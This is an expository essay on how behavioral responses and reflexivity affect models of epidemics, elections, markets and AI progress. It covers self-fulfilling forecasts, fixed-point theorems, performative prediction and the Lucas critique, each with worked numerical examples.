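# Reflexivity and Behavioral Response in Models of Markets, Epidemics and AI Progress

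## Three ways people respond to what a model describes

A newspaper's forecast that a bank will fail can empty the bank, because depositors read it and take their money out. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton contrasted a solvent bank ruined by a rumor with Halley's comet, which keeps its orbit whatever anyone predicts.

Economists, epidemiologists and people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) all model situations in which people can notice what is happening and change what they do. A behavioral response is a change in behavior caused by the conditions, rules or forecasts that a model describes. Such a response can make a model inaccurate even if it closely fitted past data.

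### Models, forecasts and projections

A model is a simplified description of some part of the world, usually a set of equations. According to Ouliaris's *Economic Models*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, economists' statistical models have inputs, outputs and parameters (also called coefficients), which are numbers that determine how much an output changes when an input changes. For example, a parameter might be the extra amount that households spend when the government cuts their income tax by $100. Modelers usually estimate parameters from past data.

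The modeler sets a model's exogenous quantities from outside, and the model's equations determine its endogenous ones. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Economic models* illustrates the difference with Thomas Malthus's account of farming and population, in which the modeler sets the state of technology and the equations determine living standards and population size. The same quantity can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another. For example, an interest rate is an input to a model of the goods market alone, but becomes an output when the modeler adds a model of the money market.

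Human behavior can sit in any of these places. In the simplest models of an epidemic, the number of new infections per day is

α × S × I,

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number who have it and can pass it on, and α is the contact rate, which reflects how often people meet and how easily the disease passes between them. Whatever people do to avoid infection has to show up in α. Breban and Vardavas (2026), in *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology*, describe two ways in which epidemiologists have left behavior out: they gave a number like α a constant value, or they assumed that the other parameters already covered it.

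A middle option is to feed in behavior from outside data, such as mobile phone records of how much people moved around. This is better than assuming constant behavior, but as Kitson, Alexander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model*, it cannot capture the loop between behavior and disease, because the modeler has in effect scheduled the behavior in advance. If the simulated outbreak turned out twice as bad, the simulated people would change their behavior only if the modeler had made it endogenous.

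How much this matters depends partly on what the modeler is claiming. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) separates forecasts from scenario projections. A forecast describes what will happen, ideally with probabilities, while a scenario projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions, usually without estimating how likely those assumptions are. For example, *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* covers a recent outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Ebola virus. It starts from 2,073 cases in July 2026 and gives three totals for mid-January 2027. The total is about 2,435 or 3,508 if growth tails off, depending on which of two standard curves it follows, and about 10,839 if cases keep rising at their recent pace. The paper presents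 all three as planning scenarios, not as predictions of the outbreak's final size.

A projection of what would happen without restrictions does not become false when a government, alarmed by it, imposes restrictions. van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) insist on this in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, and they seem right, because the projection has not been tested if its condition did not hold. But a projection can still be wrong when its stated condition does hold. Runge and colleagues note that both forecasts and projections rest on assumptions about how people behave, and people who make projections rarely list all of these assumptions as conditions. For example, the projection "if schools close, hospital admissions will fall by a third" will be wrong if the schools close and the children spend the day together at the shopping center.

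### Responses to conditions, to rules and to the forecast

It helps to sort behavioral responses by what people are reacting to.

A response to conditions is a reaction to the state of the world, and it requires no order or published number. People stay home, for example, when many around them are ill. Kitson and colleagues describe students who stay away from school after their teacher tests positive. In the infection formula, α falls because I has risen.

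A response to rules is a reaction to a policy. Firms that expect a tax credit on new machinery to expire in December will order in November what they had planned to order the following spring. People can also follow the same rule in different ways. Van Basshuysen and colleagues discuss a pandemic rule in Germany that limited gatherings to one household plus one other person. Someone could comply by seeing a different friend every night, each with a separate circle, or by seeing the same friend every time. The disease has far more routes to spread in the first case, so a modeler who knows that everyone will follow the rule still does not know α.

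A response to the forecast is a reaction to a published prediction, as when depositors withdraw their savings after a warning about their bank. Machine learning researchers study a version of this called performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality, including the thing predicted. This response occurs only if people learn of the prediction, so an analyst who thinks a bank is doomed but tells no one does not start a run. By contrast, people react to illness and tax law whether or not any modeler publishes anything.

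The same act can belong to any of the three categories. A couple might cancel dinner at a restaurant because half the office is sick, because the government has told restaurants to close at eight, or because the evening news showed a projection of hospital admissions. The table is empty in each case, but the trigger matters a good deal to the modeler. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) illustrates this with two versions of an epidemic model. In one, the contact rate depends on how many people are infected now, while in the other it depends on the predicted peak, so people can become cautious while infections are still few.

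Modelers also have to handle each trigger differently. The number of infected people is already a quantity in the model, so making α depend on it takes only one more equation, though that equation may be hard to get right. When people respond to a rule that no government has tried before, modelers may have no past behavior from which to estimate the response. To allow for responses to the forecast, modelers have to include its publication in the model, along with assumptions about who will read it and believe it.

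Some of these responses are part of a two-way loop, called reflexivity, in which beliefs about a situation change it and the changed situation alters the beliefs. The investor George Soros (2014) uses the word in roughly this sense in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*. A bank run is reflexive because frightened depositors weaken the bank, and the weaker bank frightens more depositors. The firm that orders its machinery early is probably not an example, since its order changes neither the tax law nor its beliefs about that law. Reflexivity is therefore narrower than behavioral response, and a modeler can make mistakes about either.

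### Damping and amplifying

Responses also differ in direction. A damping response pushes against the change that caused it, and an amplifying response adds to it. Climate scientists call the corresponding feedbacks negative and positive, as defined in the glossary *IPCC vocabulary* (2023). "Damping" and "amplifying" are safer words for behavior because "positive" sounds like praise, and because Soros uses "negative" when people's views and the facts draw closer together and "positive" when they drift apart.

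Each of the three triggers can produce responses that damp the outcome and responses that amplify it. People damp an epidemic when they stay home as illness spreads, and drivers amplify a gas shortage when they see lines at the stations and top up half-full tanks.

People's responses can damp or amplify a rule's effect, compared with what the rule would have done if they had otherwise carried on as before. If a city bans each car from the roads for one day a week, some households may buy a second car, which damps the effect. Firms that hurry to use an expiring tax credit amplify its effect on this year's investment but then order less next year, so whether the response damps or amplifies the effect can depend on the period measured. Both can happen in epidemics too. According to *Mechanics of pandemics*, the way people adapt can make public health measures counteract or complement one another.

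Publishing a forecast can make the predicted event less likely, in which case the forecast is self-defeating, or more likely, in which case it is self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. In the self-defeating case, a traffic service predicts that a route will be clear, and drivers switch to it and fill it up. In the self-fulfilling case, a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

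A little arithmetic shows what is at stake in getting the direction right. Suppose a shock would move some outcome by an amount u if nobody reacted, and suppose that people's reactions add b units for every unit that the outcome moves. The first reaction adds bu, the reaction to that adds b²u, and so on. As long as b lies between −1 and 1 the rounds shrink, and the total change is

y = u + bu + b²u + … = u / (1 − b).

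The outcome moves by two thirds of u with a damping response of b = −0.5, and by 2u with an amplifying response of b = 0.5. A modeler who leaves out the response predicts u in both cases, which is 50% too large in the first and 50% too small in the second. If b reaches 1, the rounds stop shrinking and the total grows until something outside the formula stops it, such as the bank running out of cash. The formula is only a guide to the logic, because real reactions come with delays and b is likely to change as people get frightened or bored.

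### The claim as four premises

An outside modeler is someone who applies quantitative methods learned in one field, often physics or mathematics, to another field's subject. A common complaint about such people is that they forget that people react, and that forecasts of AI progress suffer from the same blind spot. The complaint is easy to nod along to, partly because it runs several claims together. Taken apart, it has four premises:

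1. Behavioral responses exist in the systems that people model, and they are large.
2. Leaving them out of a model causes systematic error.
3. Outside modelers leave them out more often than specialists do.
4. Quantitative models of AI progress leave out comparable responses.

Each of these can fail separately.

The premise about size can fail because people may react too weakly or too briefly for the effect to stand out from the ordinary noise in the data. It could also hold for bank runs but fail for something slower, which is a reason to check a result from one field before applying it to another.

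Every model has errors, but Ouliaris treats errors that are consistently in one direction as a sign that at least one equation is wrong. Leaving people's response out of a model does not always cause such errors. If an epidemiologist estimates α from ten winters of flu, and parents kept feverish children home in all ten, the estimate already reflects their caution. The model will do fine as long as parents keep doing the same, but it may go wrong if the response changes in strength, say because the disease is new and people are much more afraid of it. Ouliaris also reports that some economists knowingly use equations that do not explicitly account for changes in behavior, because they think these equations predict better, especially over the near term.

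Including people's response in a model can make it less accurate. If the true value of b is −0.1, a model that ignores the response overshoots by 10 percent, while one that includes it but assumes b is −0.5 comes out about 27 percent too low.

The premise about outsiders compares them with specialists, so it needs evidence on both groups. A list of physicists whose forecasts failed would not establish it without the record of specialists who worked on the same question at the same time. A fair count would also have to separate forecasters who missed a behavioral response from those who left it out on purpose and said so.

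The premise about AI depends heavily on what "comparable" means. If a forecaster feeds a model a fixed path for what companies will spend on computer chips, the model leaves out how investors and governments would react. That omission could matter as much as leaving out a bank run or as little as a rounding error, depending on how far those reactions could move the result. If leaving them out causes little error, the model could be incomplete and still be about right.

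This premise does not depend on the one about outsiders, either. An AI forecast could be wrong because its model leaves out a behavioral response, even if economists had built the model.

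## When a published forecast changes its own outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, he thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. A forecaster could try to correct for this, but people would also react to the corrected forecast and to any further correction.

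Others described the effect without drawing Morgenstern's conclusion. Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in his 1948 essay and called the opposite case "suicidal". In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper wrote of the "Oedipus effect", after the mythical king whose parents abandoned him to escape a prophecy and so set it in motion. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace the idea to the logician John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing observations about people's conduct may influence that conduct.

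By the time Popper wrote, two papers had already shown that a forecast can change its outcome and still come true.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster does not share, from public ones, which people can react to. They asked when a public prediction of a price could be correct. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts that year.

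Write p for the published forecast and f(p) for the outcome once people have reacted to it, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is self-consistent if

f(p) = p.

All three men reached the same answer: at least one self-consistent forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps.

The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. The outcome f(p) cannot be below 0, so f(p) − p is zero or more when p = 0. The outcome cannot be above 1 either, so f(p) − p is zero or less when p = 1. If f has no jumps, f(p) − p must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, where the forecast matches the outcome. In Simon's version, anyone who draws a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, has to touch the diagonal. For forecasts of many numbers at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

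Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some supporters stay home when the lead looks safe, so every percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% costs the candidate 0.4 points. Then

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.4(p − 0.5) = 0.8 − 0.4p.

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, the candidate gets 56% and the pollster looks wrong, even though 60% was correct as a private prediction. A published forecast p is accurate when p = 0.8 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.8/1.4, or about 57.1%. Publishing that forecast still lowers the candidate's result by almost three points from the 60% expected without publication.

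John Muth built on the 1954 proofs in his 1961 theory of rational expectations, although according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) both Modigliani and Simon were critical of that theory. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties in predicting social events already arise in private prediction, before a forecast is published. This seems too optimistic, because a forecast that would remain correct after publication can exist without anyone being able to find it.

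### What the theorem leaves open

The pollster had to know f to calculate 57.1%. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster needs every equation in the model, including the one for how far people believe the forecast. If only half as many supporters react, f(p) becomes 0.7 − 0.2p and the self-consistent forecast rises to 58.3%.

The pollster may not know which way voters will respond. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute whether early leaders usually gain or lose ground, and the answer may depend on the country and the type of election. If voters move toward the leader at the same rate, 0.4 points for each point in the published forecast, then f(p) is 0.4 + 0.4p and the self-consistent forecast is 66.7%. A pollster who published 57.1% would then see a result of about 62.9%.

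There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast when the response is amplifying, because f can then cross the diagonal several times. When the response is damping throughout, as in the original election example, f falls as p rises and can cross the diagonal only once. For an amplifying example, let p be the share of a bank's depositors who, according to a forecast, will withdraw their money, and suppose that f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Then forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all self-consistent. A forecast of 40% leads 35.2% to withdraw, while a forecast of 60% leads 64.8% to withdraw, so a forecaster who keeps updating will drift toward 0% after starting at 40% and toward 100% after starting at 60%. A forecaster who knew f could therefore decide whether the bank survived by publishing 0% or 100%, and either forecast would prove correct.

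*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on the risks of AI systems trained to predict, gives the example of a model that forecasts stock prices for people who trade on its output. A forecast of a market decline could come true by causing a sell-off. If several different forecasts would each come true once published, the model's accuracy does not ensure that it will give one that leads to an outcome its users want.

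Republishing doesn't always lead to a self-consistent forecast either. It does in the original election example. If the pollster publishes 60% and then keeps publishing the result that the last forecast would produce, the sequence runs 60%, 56%, 57.6%, 57.0%, 57.2%, and the gap to the self-consistent forecast shrinks to 0.4 times its previous size at each step. But suppose voters react more strongly, so that f(p) = 1.4 − 1.5p for forecasts between 40% and 80%, and the result stays at 80% for lower forecasts and 20% for higher ones. The self-consistent forecast is then 56%. A pollster who starts one point away, at 57%, gets 54.5%, 58.3%, 52.6% and 61.1%, and ends up alternating between 20% and 80%. Close to a self-consistent forecast, republishing converges if the slope of f is between −1 and 1.

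The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about a sequence like this, in which republished forecasts eventually become correct. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that this was a tempting mistake. They had proved that a correct forecast exists. One does exist in the example with the stronger reaction, even though republishing never reaches it.

A small forecast error can affect whether farm prices settle. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild extended the theorem in 1964 to a market in which farmers decide what to plant based on the price they expect. With a perfect public forecast, and under certain stability conditions, the price swings less and less until it settles, but with an imperfect forecast it never reaches equilibrium.

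In Palacio-Vera's own model, correct public forecasts are more achievable in some situations because people revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, a public forecast can be correct even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If nearly everyone copies everyone else, as in a bank run, a correct forecast depends on the forecaster's credibility.

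In an uncertain economy, a forecast can at best be statistically correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even such a forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later made the cautious claim that a correct prediction exists in "most cases" of self-defeating public prediction.

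### Aubert's objection

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's central assumption that a vote share is continuous, arguing that it moves in steps because voters come in whole numbers. He also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society, and thought the proof redundant because some published election forecasts had come true. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow likewise insisted that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems like choices.

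For vote shares, the steps themselves hardly matter, because one vote in an electorate of a million is 0.0001 percentage points. If the real result always stays within one vote of some continuous function f, a forecast that is self-consistent for f will miss by at most one vote.

The objection is much stronger when many people change their minds at the same point. Suppose the candidate gets 60% if the forecast is 55% or lower, but any higher forecast makes all the complacent supporters stay home, leaving the candidate with 52%. No forecast is then self-consistent. The same can happen when the forecaster predicts a category instead of a quantity. A reader who replied to the blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* made a similar distinction, saying that people can usually find a stable prediction for something like degrees of warming, but perhaps not for the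 winner of an election or the half-marathon time of a friend determined to prove them wrong.

Whether f has jumps depends on how people react, so Aubert was right that mathematics cannot settle it. The sociologist Richard Henshel thought continuous reactions were so rare in society that the theorem would hardly ever apply, though *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* also notes that the theorem's logic and mathematics have withstood several challenges. The objection that the theorem is redundant is weaker. A successful forecast may have come true because few voters read it, but the theorem covers forecasts that people do react to.

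Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around the jumps by letting the forecaster randomize. In his example, the true probability of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is right. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a number very slightly above it, the average forecast matches how often the event happens. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to do this from data, for outcomes within a fixed range, however abruptly people respond.

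But the forecasts in that example are nearly useless, because they are always about 50% and so explain none of the variation in what happens. A forecaster who always published 0% would do far better, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time. Randomizing is also better suited to a forecaster who makes thousands of similar predictions than to one who publishes a single number before a national election.

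### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers encountered the problem in models that make many predictions about individuals. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of feedback a general mathematical form.

Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people start using it. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z, for example by squaring the difference between the prediction and the outcome. In ordinary machine learning, the modeler looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution. Once D depends on θ, there are two different things to look for:

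- A stable model θ_S has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself. For every other θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ_S) over D(θ_S) is no higher than the average of ℓ(z; θ) over that same D(θ_S).
- An optimal model θ_O has the lowest average loss when each model faces the data that it would produce. For every other θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ_O) over D(θ_O) is no higher than the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ).

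Someone who checks a stable model against current data will find no reason to change it. Using a different model would change the data, however, and that model might do better on the new data than the stable model does on the current data.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. The forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. With squared error, the stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, but heads comes up only about 77% of the time. It overstates the chance of heads but has a slightly lower average loss, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it makes the coin more predictable.

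A video platform can reduce its prediction errors by finding out what people like or by pushing them toward what it already predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering, and the platform's error rate alone does not show which one occurred.

In practice, companies usually deal with changing data by retraining: they fit the model to the latest data, release it and repeat. This is the machine learning version of republishing a forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

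ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the election forecast with squared error, γ equals β and ε is 0.4, so the factor is 0.4, as before. When ε is too large, retraining can cycle forever.

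*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) weakens these conditions. It gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Crossing the cutoff changes a student's prospects abruptly, so there may be no stable model. Even when one exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no fast general method exists. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among the models that a "no-regret" learning method produces. Such a method's average loss over a long run is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. The random choice is approximately stable however people respond, but its predictions need not be good, as Perdomo's 50% forecasts show.

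In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers predictions that very strongly influence their own outcomes. In his simplest model, the average outcome is s + b × (prediction), where s is a stable signal, such as a video's quality, and b is the strength of the feedback. If b is 1.5, plain retraining pushes predictions up without limit. Hardt adds a penalty δ for large predictions, and retraining then converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With b = 1.5 and δ = 1, predicted watch times settle at 2s and actual watch times at 4s. The predictions are half the actual values, but they rank the videos correctly. A correct ranking may be enough for a video site, but not for a pollster.

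Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining. If the feedback is linear and constant, two rounds are enough to calculate its strength and the stable point. In the election example, cutting the forecast from 60% to 56% raises the result from 56% to 57.6%. The slope is therefore 1.6/(−4) = −0.4, which puts the stable point at 57.1%. The method fails if voters' reactions drift between rounds, as they might well do between elections.

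### Self-fulfilling forecasts hide mistakes

King and Mertens argue that a self-fulfilling forecast, by coming true, removes the evidence that would have revealed a mistake. They imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, after a software bug has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places, where the officers then record more crime, so the predictions seem to work. Another captain only rotates which officers patrol those places, finds that the crime figures don't match the predictions, and starts looking for the fault. A captain who kept officers away from the predicted places would also notice a mismatch, because the forecasts would be self-defeating.

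Even if the extra patrols don't affect how many crimes people commit, they can make the prediction come true by changing how many the police record.

King and Mertens trace most such cases to what they call a process mistake: treating something as independent of your actions when your use of the prediction affects it. In a well-known experiment from 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain children were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. They had picked the children at random, about 20% of the school, yet eight months later these children's IQ scores had risen more than their classmates'. A teacher who took the prediction for a fact about the child would have seen it confirmed. (King and Mertens also cite a later review that warns against overstating such effects.)

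People sometimes know that they are making a prediction come true. Doctors may predict that a comatose patient will do badly and withdraw life support for that reason, knowing that the patient will die as a result. But they can't tell from the death whether the patient would have done badly with continued treatment. A long record of correct predictions is therefore weaker evidence of skill when people act on the predictions in ways that help them come true.

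### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A self-defeating forecast can make a competent forecaster look incompetent. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast, which can prompt drastic public health action and then seem inaccurate in hindsight.

Suppose that a town has a 40% chance of flooding this winter, or 5% if the council puts up temporary barriers, and that the council will do so only if the published risk is at least 20%. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the barriers go up and the risk falls to 5%. If the forecaster publishes 5%, the council does nothing and the risk is 40%. No single published number matches the risk that results from publishing it. Perdomo's trick would partly work. Over many winters, the forecaster could publish 20% about 57% of the time and 19.9% otherwise, and the town would flood in about 20% of winters.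 The forecasts would be accurate on average, but only by leaving the town without barriers in 43% of winters.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts instead. The forecaster can publish "40% without barriers, 5% with them", and both numbers can be right whatever the council does. The council also learns how much the barriers would help. The post suggests that unstated conditions may explain some of the disagreement among experts about catastrophic risks, because some experts assume a strong response from society and others do not. It also says some climate scientists worry that if their predictions accounted for society's response, people might relax and not respond.

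Scoring conditional forecasts is harder than making them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of flooding without barriers and a 5% chance with them, then the barriers go up and the winter is dry. Under squared error, the 5% forecast has a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025, while the 40% forecast gets no score because its condition did not hold. A forecaster who had said 90% without barriers and 5% with them would get the same score, so exaggerating the danger carries no penalty if people heed the warning. Scoring the 40% forecast against the dry winter anyway would be worse, since it would penalize the forecaster for persuading people to act.

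Someone scoring a flood forecast could look at towns that ignored similar warnings, but these may differ from the towns that acted, perhaps because they stand on higher ground. King and Mertens note that a study with a control group in which nobody uses the predictions could separate a prediction's accuracy from its effects. Such a study is feasible for a test of "late bloomers" in schools, but few people would want to withhold flood warnings from half the towns on a river.

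Economists have made some progress in evaluating forecasts that are published often. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) cites Faust and Wright's statistical tests for conditional forecasts, and Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld's comparison of inflation forecasts from central banks that made different assumptions about future monetary policy. Forecasts of rare disasters provide far fewer cases to compare.

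Sometimes the scorer can check a part of the forecast that the response did not affect. If a river gauge shows that the water rose above the town's ordinary defenses, the warning was justified even though the barriers held the river back. In an epidemic, people's precautions change the number of infections, so the scorer needs a model to estimate what would have happened without them.

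## The Lucas critique of economic policy models

The Lucas critique is that estimates of how people behave under one policy may not predict the effects of another, because people may make their decisions differently once the policy changes. Suppose households spent $60 of every $100 they gained from past income tax cuts, all of which were permanent. If the next cut will last only a year, households may save most of it, and a model that assumes they will spend 60% will overestimate the boost to spending.

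In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas turned this problem into a general objection to the large statistical models that governments and forecasting firms were using. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) describes the critique as about as close to a natural law as macroeconomics gets, but notes that other economists had found little evidence for it. The critique's logic is much easier to establish than the size of the effect it describes.

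### Why the parameters can change

Lucas wrote the standard framework as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, such as its output and prices, x(t) covers government policy and other outside influences, and ε(t) is random shocks. F is the form of the equations, and θ is the list of parameters, including the households' 60%. To compare two policies, a modeler estimates θ from past data, feeds in each policy's path of x, and sees which produces the better y.

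The comparison works only if θ is the same for both paths, and Lucas argued that it generally would not be. The equations summarize decisions about saving, hiring and investing, which depend on what people expect. For example, a firm deciding whether to build a factory has to estimate future taxes. If the government changes how it sets taxes, a sensible firm changes its estimate, and its reaction to today's tax rate changes too. Keeping θ fixed means assuming that people still expect the old policy after the government has dropped it.

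A parameter that does keep its value when the policy changes is policy-invariant. To find out which ones do, Lucas proposed treating policy as a rule:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)),

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

The numbers in λ describe the rule, such as how far a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises by a percentage point. The term η(t) is a random departure from the rule. A change in λ affects the economy directly through x and indirectly through θ(λ). The older models included only the direct effect, so modelers now have to estimate how θ depends on λ.

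Lucas thought this was possible only when people understand the rule. If a government makes a string of unannounced decisions, people gradually work out what it is doing, and θ changes in ways that modelers cannot predict. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

### Rational expectations

To work out θ(λ), a modeler has to assume something about what people expect. Lucas used rational expectations, John Muth's assumption that the probabilities people assign to events match the true ones, given the information they have. People can still be wrong under this assumption, but not consistently in the same direction, so farmers would not overestimate the price of wheat year after year. Some models of AI progress make the stronger assumption that planners have perfect foresight, meaning they know the future exactly.

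A rational expectation is a self-consistent forecast, correct on average, that everyone in the model holds. Soros rejects this demanding assumption, but the Lucas critique can hold without it, because parameters can shift whenever people's expectations respond to policy. Rational expectations adds a prediction of how far the parameters will shift. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Franco Modigliani, a leading figure among the modelers whom Lucas attacked, agreed that policy can change the structure of the economy but objected to how Lucas's school applied the point.

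In Lucas's example of household spending, incomes change partly for lasting reasons and partly for passing ones, and households spend according to what they expect to earn in the long run. Muth had shown that the best forecast of such incomes is a weighted average of past incomes, with the most weight on recent years. An economist who relates spending to past incomes in this way will get an excellent fit.

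Now the government announces a permanent income supplement. Households that believe the announcement raise their spending at once by the full amount, but the fitted equation treats the supplement like past rises in income, many of which were temporary. Suppose each earlier year counts 0.6 times as much as the one after it, and households value next year's income at 95% of this year's. The equation then predicts only 43% of the true response in the first year, 66% in the second and 79% in the third. The error fades with time, but Lucas showed that it can persist forever if the supplement grows every year.

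### Good forecasts from a model with drifting parameters

If θ were fixed, a model that forecast the next quarter well would also be good at comparing policies, since both tasks depend on the same F and θ. Lucas thought the models' forecasts were good and would get better, but he denied that short-term accuracy was evidence that a model could compare policies well.

Lucas noted that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, even though more data would have improved their estimates if θ were fixed, and that they often re-estimated their equations. When an equation's recent errors all ran in one direction, they adjusted its next forecasts to compensate. These habits make sense if θ drifts. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had described such drift as a random walk, in which θ equals its previous value plus a random step. If the typical step is 0.02 per quarter, the typical change is 0.02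 after one quarter but 0.2 after 25 years, and it keeps growing over longer periods. A forecaster who constantly re-estimates can therefore forecast well every quarter with a model that is useless for comparing two policies over decades.

Lucas suspected that some of the drift came from people adapting to policy changes. He also mentioned new technology as a cause, but did not measure how much each contributed. A reader's comment under Glasner's blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) quotes a later complaint by Thomas Sargent, Lucas's frequent coauthor, that the drift and the paper's worked examples are largely unrelated. Each example has a fixed structure, so data from it would show no drift. The complaint seems fair. The drift shows that accurate forecasts do not guarantee reliable policy simulations, but it does not show that policy caused the drift.

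Short-term forecasts can also be unreliable. If a government imposes an income tax surcharge that everyone knows will be temporary, households will cut their spending by less than they would for a lasting tax. The share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately, which sharply increases the forecaster's error.

### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of new machinery, often to encourage firms to invest during a slump. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such tax changes in 1967. Lucas considered their work an example of this kind of forecasting at its best, but they assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent, when a credit intended to fight a slump works because firms expect it to end.

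In Lucas's model, a firm bases its decision on the cost of using a machine for one year, which depends partly on what the machine will be worth afterward. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. Lucas set the cost of capital (the yearly return the firm must earn on its money) at 14% and depreciation at 15% a year. Without the credit, the firm has $114 tied up by the end of the year and owns 85% of a machine, worth $85, so the year's use has cost $29.

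A permanent credit cuts the price of a new machine to $90. It also cuts the value of a used one to $76.50, because nobody will pay more for used equipment than the same capacity would cost new after the credit. If firms expect the credit to end next year, they expect the used machine to be worth $85 again, so they have a strong reason to buy now.

| What firms expect | Price plus 14% | Value a year later | Cost of the year's use |
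|---|---|---|---|
| No credit now or later | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Credit now and permanently | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| Credit now, none next year | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |
| No credit now, credit next year | $114.00 | $76.50 | $37.50 |

Introducing a permanent credit lowers the cost by $2.90. If the credit instead comes and goes every year, and firms know this, the cost falls from $37.50 to $17.60 when the credit comes on, a drop of $19.90. Lucas assumed a straight-line demand curve, so the amount of machinery firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost. The temporary credit therefore has about 7 times the effect a modeler would predict by treating it as permanent.

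His more realistic case has a credit that lasts one year and then stays off for five years on average. In an off year, firms see a one-in-five chance that it will return in the next year. They expect the used machine to be worth $83.30, so the year's use costs $30.70. Switching on the credit lowers this by $13.10, about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent credit. In general, if q is the chance that an absent credit appears next year and p is the chance that an existing one continues, the ratio is

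[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ),

where r is the cost of capital and δ is depreciation.

Part of the factor of 7 comes from firms holding back investment in years without the credit. Compared with a country that never offers a credit, the temporary credit lowers the cost by $11.40, which is only 3.9 times the effect of the permanent one. Lucas warned that his ratio does not measure the effect of introducing such a policy where none existed. He also assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought that slower adjustment would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat.

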